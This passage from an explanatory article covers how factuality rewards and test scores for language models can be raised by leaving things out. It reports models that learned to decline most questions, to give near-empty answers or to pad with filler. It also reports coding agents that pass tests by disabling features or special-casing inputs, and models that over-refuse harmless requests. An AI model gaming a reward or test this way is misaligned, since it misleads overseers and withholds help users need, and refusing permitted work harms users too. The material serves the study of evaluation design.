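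Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. The method compares each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the same question. They tested it in 20 combinations of model and question set. At the median, the error rate of sentences the model wrote itself fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more such sentences that the passages supported.

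This is strong evidence that a better reward can avoid the shortcuts in the table. But two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained model's answers only about as good as the untrained model's. The reward also does not use a list of what an answer should contain, so a model can still earn full credit for sentences that miss the main point.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

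Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent several shortcuts at once. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to reason before it answers questions without search. For a response with F supported claims out of T,

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · w

The first term is the smoothed precision described earlier, and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

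The researchers then trained models with different combinations of terms. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, so a figure below 50% means training made the responses worse in GPT-4o's judgment.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
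| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light weight on detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

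Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. This may be partly because the smoothing slightly favors longer answers when precision is equal. However, the win rate fell to 43.5%, which the researchers attribute partly to facts that were less relevant to the question.

Adding the reward for detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The model padded its answers with general statements that were true but not very relevant. Someone who saw only the precision and the number of supported claims would have thought this model was much better than the one trained on precision alone.

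The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. This version is the paper's main model and has no separate term for detail. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it writes 23% more supported claims. Adding a heavy weight on detail made the model write many more supported claims, but it also wrote more unsupported ones, and the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

The drop in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9% under the light weight on detail (λ = 0.01) is harder to explain, because doubling the supported claims from 30 to 60 adds less than 0.01 to the reward. That incentive seems too small to cause the whole drop, so some of it may come from chance differences between training runs. With λ = 0.1, the same doubling adds about 0.07, not far below the 0.1 for winning the comparison, so a return to padding is easier to understand.

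A win rate is also only an indirect measure of relevance, because a judge may prefer a response for its style. The study had no human evaluation. In one published answer, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model improves on the original model by leaving out a founder and a number of annual visits that the original had invented. A possible remaining weakness is that it gives the hospital's address and founding date twice each.

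### All-or-nothing rewards

Some developers reward a response only if all of it passes the check. This rule can favor short answers even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a response with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time, although both have an expected precision of 95%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind to train two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. A long-form answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for thin content. Despite the deduction for thin content, the models learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative replies.

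The results below are for the version in which the models also summarized their reasoning for the checker. The last column is the share of supported claims multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model and test | Claims supported | Claims per response | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, questions about a supplied document | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
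| Qwen3, LongFact | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3, biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

In the first three rows, higher precision came with a large loss of supported information. On biographies, however, Qwen3 wrote half as many claims but a larger number of supported ones. It also learned to decline about 30% of the biography prompts. The share of its biographies without errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts a refusal as correct, so refusals probably account for most of the increase.

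On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely rose until later. Declining to answer is evidently much easier to learn than answering correctly.

Wang and colleagues tried two other rewards for making answers more informative:

- **Comparison with the original model:** A judge gave a bonus if the new answer was more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This failed to raise the number of claims by a meaningful amount. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors.
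- **Ratio of claims:** The reward rose with the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This did make answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three long-answer tests. The ratio counted every claim, including false ones, so inventing facts could raise it.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had much better results with an all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3-8B and reduced the share of incorrect claims in its long answers by 39.3%, while the answers kept nearly as many correct claims as before. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, fell by only 1.4%. A graded reward based on VERISCORE lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%.

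Two design differences may explain why this model kept its detail and Wang and colleagues' models did not. Chen, Asai and colleagues withheld the reward only if the evidence contradicted the response, so deleting a claim that the evidence didn't cover would not raise the reward. They also kept the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues removed. Neither study tested these differences separately. The reward alone doesn't close the deletion loophole, because an empty response contradicts nothing and would still earn the full reward.

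### Five methods tested again

Most of these results come from the people who designed the reward. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran five published methods, first in setups close to the originals. They call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues FactGRPO.

| Method | What training rewards | Original claim | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
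| FLAME | Higher precision, through DPO | Biography FActScore 5.6 points above standard DPO; 51.2% win rate against it | 2.6 points above; 37.7% win rate |
| FactAlign | A high F1@100, plus support for each sentence | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points after retraining |
| KnowRL | +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, +1 for declining, plus format and factual reasoning | SimpleQA accuracy up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Released model: up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
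| FactGRPO | Precision, detail and relevance | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Answers that suit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision up 1.2 points without its final search stage | Up 0.3 points |

None of the methods reproduced in full, but some failures are more serious than others. FLAME still improved factuality, though by less than originally reported, but its claim to preserve helpfulness did not hold up. FactAlign's released model still beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The attempt to retrain it failed, but that attempt left out a set of general training examples that the original method used. FAITH reported a gain of about ten points for its full system, but most of that gain came from a search stage that the rerun did not include.

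KnowRL's gain reproduced only because the score excludes refusals. The released model declined 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% for its starting model. The starting model answered 9 of its 449 attempted questions correctly (2.0%), and the released model answered 2 of 35 correctly (5.7%).

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, which helps explain this. A model with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average by answering, so declining is the better choice whenever p is below 2/3. This matches the earlier threshold rule when a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good. But the incentive does not always determine what the model learns. Several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model declining almost everything, while a run with the paper's settings and its initial supervised stage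 kept refusals near 0.2%.

### A common test

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results the same way. The table shows the scores for biographies. The last two columns count only claims that were both supported and relevant to the prompt.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance | F1@20 with relevance |
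|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH had the highest precision, so a developer who chose a method by precision would have chosen it. But it also had by far the lowest F1@20, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography. Its biographies were about three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They were already that short after FAITH's first stage, which trains a model on short answers to trivia questions, so the reinforcement learning stage did not cause this.

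On a second set of prompts, Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's responses contained no claims. Its precision was 0.101, the lowest of the five methods, when those responses were scored as 0, and 0.781 when they were left out. The two figures imply that only about 13% of the responses contained any claims, so FAITH's apparently excellent score depends on leaving out the rest.

Apart from FAITH's very short biographies, the only significant improvement over the untrained model was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies, measured after the relevance filter. That gain was no longer significant when the target rose from 20 claims to 23. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% for FactGRPO and to 17.0% for FAITH.

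### Filler claims in training

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The response scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. A plain refusal contains no claims, so it would have scored 0 for precision and at most 0.1 for relevance. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67 for precision.

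These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term. A second run included it with a weight of 0.1 and produced similar results. The judge preferred the new response in about a third of cases, so relevance added only 0.03 to the average reward.

The evidence that training made the model write more filler is weaker. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler claims, but this was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. The reward clearly allowed padding, but this short training run did not make the model pad much more than before.

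For all the methods that gave long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are probably overestimates, because when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with nearly all of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

### How much do the failed reruns show?

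The common test used one model with 8 billion parameters and trained each method once. It trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of updating the whole model. FactGRPO was trained for only 400 steps, compared with roughly 3,700 in the published training. Its average reward barely rose, so this was not a fair test of the method and does little to disprove the original gain of 23.1 points.

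A separate rerun raises more doubt about that gain. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a reward for precision, detail and relevance. The table shows averages over five test sets, with recall measured as in F1@K.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 63.0 | 67.7 → 80.6 | 61.5 → 68.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 → 54.4 | 63.2 → 73.5 | 55.8 → 59.5 |
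| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 60.6 → 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 60.3 | 79.4 → 78.0 | 65.6 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 64.9 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 67.5 → 69.2 |

The reward made Llama-3.1-8B write more supported claims without making it more precise, and it gave the two smaller Qwen models no overall gain. But in this rerun, Luo and colleagues used the reward as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. They also used different training prompts and a different checker. The original result may depend on training details that neither rerun matched.

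Their own method trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. GPT-5 prepared the training answers by removing or softening content that came from unreliable steps, without adding anything new. Training on these answers raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2 to 70.8 but lowered its recall from 79.4 to 73.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rose. Training on selective deletion can therefore improve the balance between precision and recall, though the Qwen model still lost some supported information.

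Amatya and colleagues asked all five groups about differences between their papers and the code or models they had released. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time Amatya and colleagues published. It supplied training data for the missing search stage but confirmed that the stage's settings for Llama-3 were lost, so the method's largest reported gain remains untested.

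## Where else does leaving things out raise a score?

Many scores outside factuality are also rates, which rise when hard cases are left out of the output or the denominator. Translation programs, software repair tools and hospitals have all improved their figures this way. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create the opposite problem by rewarding answers that a model should have left out.

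### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a paper on British monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists among the papers from a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to set targets for measures of the money supply that had moved closely with national income, but the link often broke down once a measure became a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart as writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control.

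*Embedded Agency* describes several ways this can happen. A measure may be an imperfect guide, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Optimization can also push past the range in which the measure was a good guide, a problem known as extremal Goodhart. Editor C's biography is an example, because precision is a poor guide to the quality of a text with only one claim.

### When is a score hackable?

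Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two scores, such as a proxy that developers can measure and the true objective. A policy π is a rule for behaving, which for a language model means the probability of each response to each prompt, and J(π) is its expected score. Two scores are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

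J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. In the running example, we can take factual precision as the proxy and the number of supported facts about the person as the true objective.

| Change of editor | Precision | Supported facts | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | 0.60 → 1.00 | 6 → 1 | Yes |
| From B to C | 1.00 → 1.00 | 6 → 1 | No, precision ties |
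| From B to C, with slight doubt about the claims | 0.98 → 0.99 | 5.88 → 0.99 | Yes |

The last row assumes that B's six claims have an average 98% chance of being supported and that C keeps one with a 99% chance. When every claim is certain to be supported, B and C have the same precision, so moving from B to C doesn't raise the score. When the claims are slightly uncertain, as in this row, C has the higher expected precision, so dropping the other five claims does raise the expected score.

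Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how much a proxy can safely leave out. Suppose the owner values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at one point each. If the robot earns points only for the attic and bedroom, no change can raise its score and make the owner worse off. If it earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a proxy can safely ignore some things if they matter no more in total than any one thing it counts. Precision fails this test badly, because it ignores how many supported claims a text contains.

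Their main theorem shows that if a model can follow any policy, including random mixtures of policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same score, which makes it useless.

To see why, suppose the proxy and the true objective are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One policy is best on both, another is worst on both, and a third scores 0.8 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true objective. Following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time scores 0.6 on each. Switching from this mixture to the third policy raises the proxy score to 0.8 and lowers the true score to 0.4. The same argument works for any policy whose two scores differ.

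The result is less strict for a finite list of policies, where an imperfect but unhackable proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions under which one exists. The original theorem wrongly included some cases with only two policies, where a proxy that ranks one above the other must either match the true ranking or reverse it.

A hackable score will not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts any disagreement between the scores, even over policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and recommend limiting how far developers optimize a proxy and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

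Developers can also repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe self-driving cars that are rewarded for a high average speed and could learn to block highway on-ramps. In their method, people compare pairs of runs, and these comparisons are used to learn a correction to the reward. The method penalizes changes to the reward on pairs it already ranked as people did, much as a penalty on edits protects the correct parts of a text. On a set of reward-hacking tests, it consistently did better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

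### Machine translation

Designers of translation scores ran into the deletion loophole more than 20 years ago. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scores a translation by the share of its words and word sequences that appear in human reference translations. By that measure alone, "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 if the references contain "the", so *BLEU* counts each word at most as many times as it appears in any single reference. This reduces the score to 2 out of 7.

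That rule doesn't stop very short translations from scoring well. For a sentence about the army obeying the party, the output "of the" has perfect precision for single words and word pairs. Recall would normally solve this, but it works poorly with several references. If they read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the translation "I always invariably perpetually do" has the highest recall but is clearly the worst.

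Papineni and colleagues instead multiply precision by a brevity penalty. With c for the length of the translation and r for the reference length closest to it,

penalty = 1 if c > r

penalty = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The reference closest in length to "of the" has 16 words, so the penalty would be exp(−7), or about 0.0009. A 12-word translation would keep 72% of its score. Translations longer than the reference need no separate penalty, because words that match no reference already lower precision.

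BLEU adds up lengths over the whole test set before applying its brevity penalty, because a sentence-by-sentence penalty would be too harsh on small length differences in short sentences. A system can therefore shorten a difficult sentence without penalty if it writes more elsewhere. The penalty still suits translation better than a fixed minimum of ten claims suits biographies, because the references show how long each text should be.

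### Program repair

Automated program repair is the closest parallel to factual correction. A repair tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, tries changes, and accepts a patch if the patched program passes every test. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches from three such tools. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every test input, and correct if it removes the fault.

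They found that most plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. They then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality.

| Tool | Faults reportedly fixed | Faults with a plausible patch | Faults with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
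| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Kali did at least as well as the three more complex tools. Reported fixes far outnumbered plausible patches because some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not what it output. Some patches also removed useful features or introduced security flaws.

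Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on those faults. It produced no patches. The better tests closed the loophole but did not help GenProg find real repairs. Kali's deletions still had some use, because they often showed developers which lines contained the fault.

Tools of this kind are likely to find an incorrect patch before a correct one. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied the sets of changes that two later tools could try. They found that these sets typically contained at most one correct patch per fault, and that incorrect patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common.

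AI coding agents are far more capable, but passing the tests is still an incomplete measure of their work. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. It generated extra tests to compare the patches with the developers' fixes, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that around 20% of passing patches lack functionality in the developers' fix, and more than 10% include unrelated changes. Some of these patches may be valid, because the problem descriptions allow different solutions.

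*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that an agent can pass a security test by disabling the vulnerable feature or by adding a special case for the test's input. Developers increasingly train models on passing attempts, so each false pass can teach a model to write similar patches. Testing the features a patch should preserve would catch many deletions, just as comparing claims before and after a correction would catch lost facts.

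### Summaries that copy

A summary is faithful if its source supports its claims. Copying sentences from the source easily achieves this, and the question-answering models that Pham and colleagues trained learned the same shortcut. Copying leaves out the hard part of the task, which is to condense and combine the source in new words.

An invented comparison shows how copying can mislead. Two systems each write 100 sentences, and their sources support every copied sentence.

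| System | Copied sentences | Original sentences | Supported original sentences | Overall faithfulness | Faithfulness of original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 7 | 97% | 70% |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 53 | 93% | 88% |

The first system has the higher overall score but is less reliable when it writes its own sentences. Evaluators can avoid the error by comparing systems that copy equally often, or by scoring copied and original sentences separately. Copying is not always a fault, since a reader may prefer the exact wording of a contract or a medical warning.

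### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a safety test that contains only harmful requests. Such a test would rank a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones above a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones.

A test that includes only harmful requests doesn't measure how many harmless ones a model refuses. If ten in every 10,000 requests are harmful, then over 10,000 requests the second model stops an average of 0.4 more harmful requests than the first and refuses about 3,700 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if a single harmful answer would be catastrophic.

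The fix is to test models on both harmful and harmless requests and report both refusal rates. The most useful harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model will refuse this question if it reacts to the word "kill" instead of understanding what is being asked.

### Hospitals and surgeons

Hospitals in England had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, describes how the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that some patients had to wait in ambulances until managers were sure the hospital could see them in time. A patient who waited three hours in an ambulance and three and a half inside would count as seen within four hours, despite waiting six and a half. Starting the clock when the ambulance arrives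 would remove the incentive to keep patients outside.

Hospitals also brought in extra emergency staff and canceled scheduled operations while their performance was being measured. This may have sped up emergency care but disadvantaged people whose waiting times the target did not cover.

Published death rates can give surgeons a similar incentive. Suppose a surgeon has 90 routine patients with a 1% risk of dying and 10 high-risk patients with a 20% risk. Operating on all of them gives an expected death rate of 2.9%. Turning away the high-risk patients lowers it to 1.0%. But if half of those patients die without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 rise from 2.9 to 5.9.

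Comparing actual deaths with the number expected for each surgeon's patients removes much of this advantage. In the example, the surgeon would get the same adjusted score either way. The adjustment depends on accurate risk estimates, and a surgeon could still gain by avoiding patients who are sicker than the formula predicts.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models have the opposite fault. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might still score an admission of uncertainty below a flawed answer.

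When a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Suppose two models can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that leaves those blank scores 60, while the one that guesses averages 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Adding a separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess as long as the main leaderboards rank the guessing model higher.

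A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses k points, then by the earlier threshold rule for keeping a claim, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is above k/(1 + k). The table shows the expected score for answering under this scoring.

| Chance of being correct | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
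|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's average score falls from 70 to 40, while the other model still gets 60. Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt them too.

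Benchmarks have been slow to change. In November 2025, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* listed eight widely cited tests that still gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, all among the ten that Kalai and colleagues had examined. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* still describes SWE-bench as scoring each task 1 or 0. Some newer tests, such as the FACTS Leaderboard, report accuracy on attempted questions alongside their main score.

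Developers can also change the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence along with its answer, then awards one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the stated confidence is q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, but loses 0.33 if it states 95%. Guessing still raises the expected reward slightly, so the benefit to users depends on whether they see the stated confidence and know how to use it.

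### When adding raises the score

Some scores are easier to exploit by adding material. Recall rises when a writer includes every possible fact, and padding can raise scores based on claim counts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical model of human preferences that learns to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing against it would produce longer answers that are no better. A penalty for short answers would make this problem worse, so evaluators need to know whether a score can be raised by omission or by padding before they choose a fix.

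Leaving things out can also be the right choice. Someone who asks for a one-sentence summary wants most of the source left out, and a safety test should reward refusing a truly dangerous request. A developer may disable a vulnerable feature until a fix is ready, and a surgeon may turn away a patient for whom an operation is riskier than the disease. To distinguish these decisions from score-chasing, an evaluator has to look at what happened to the people who needed the missing feature or were refused the operation.
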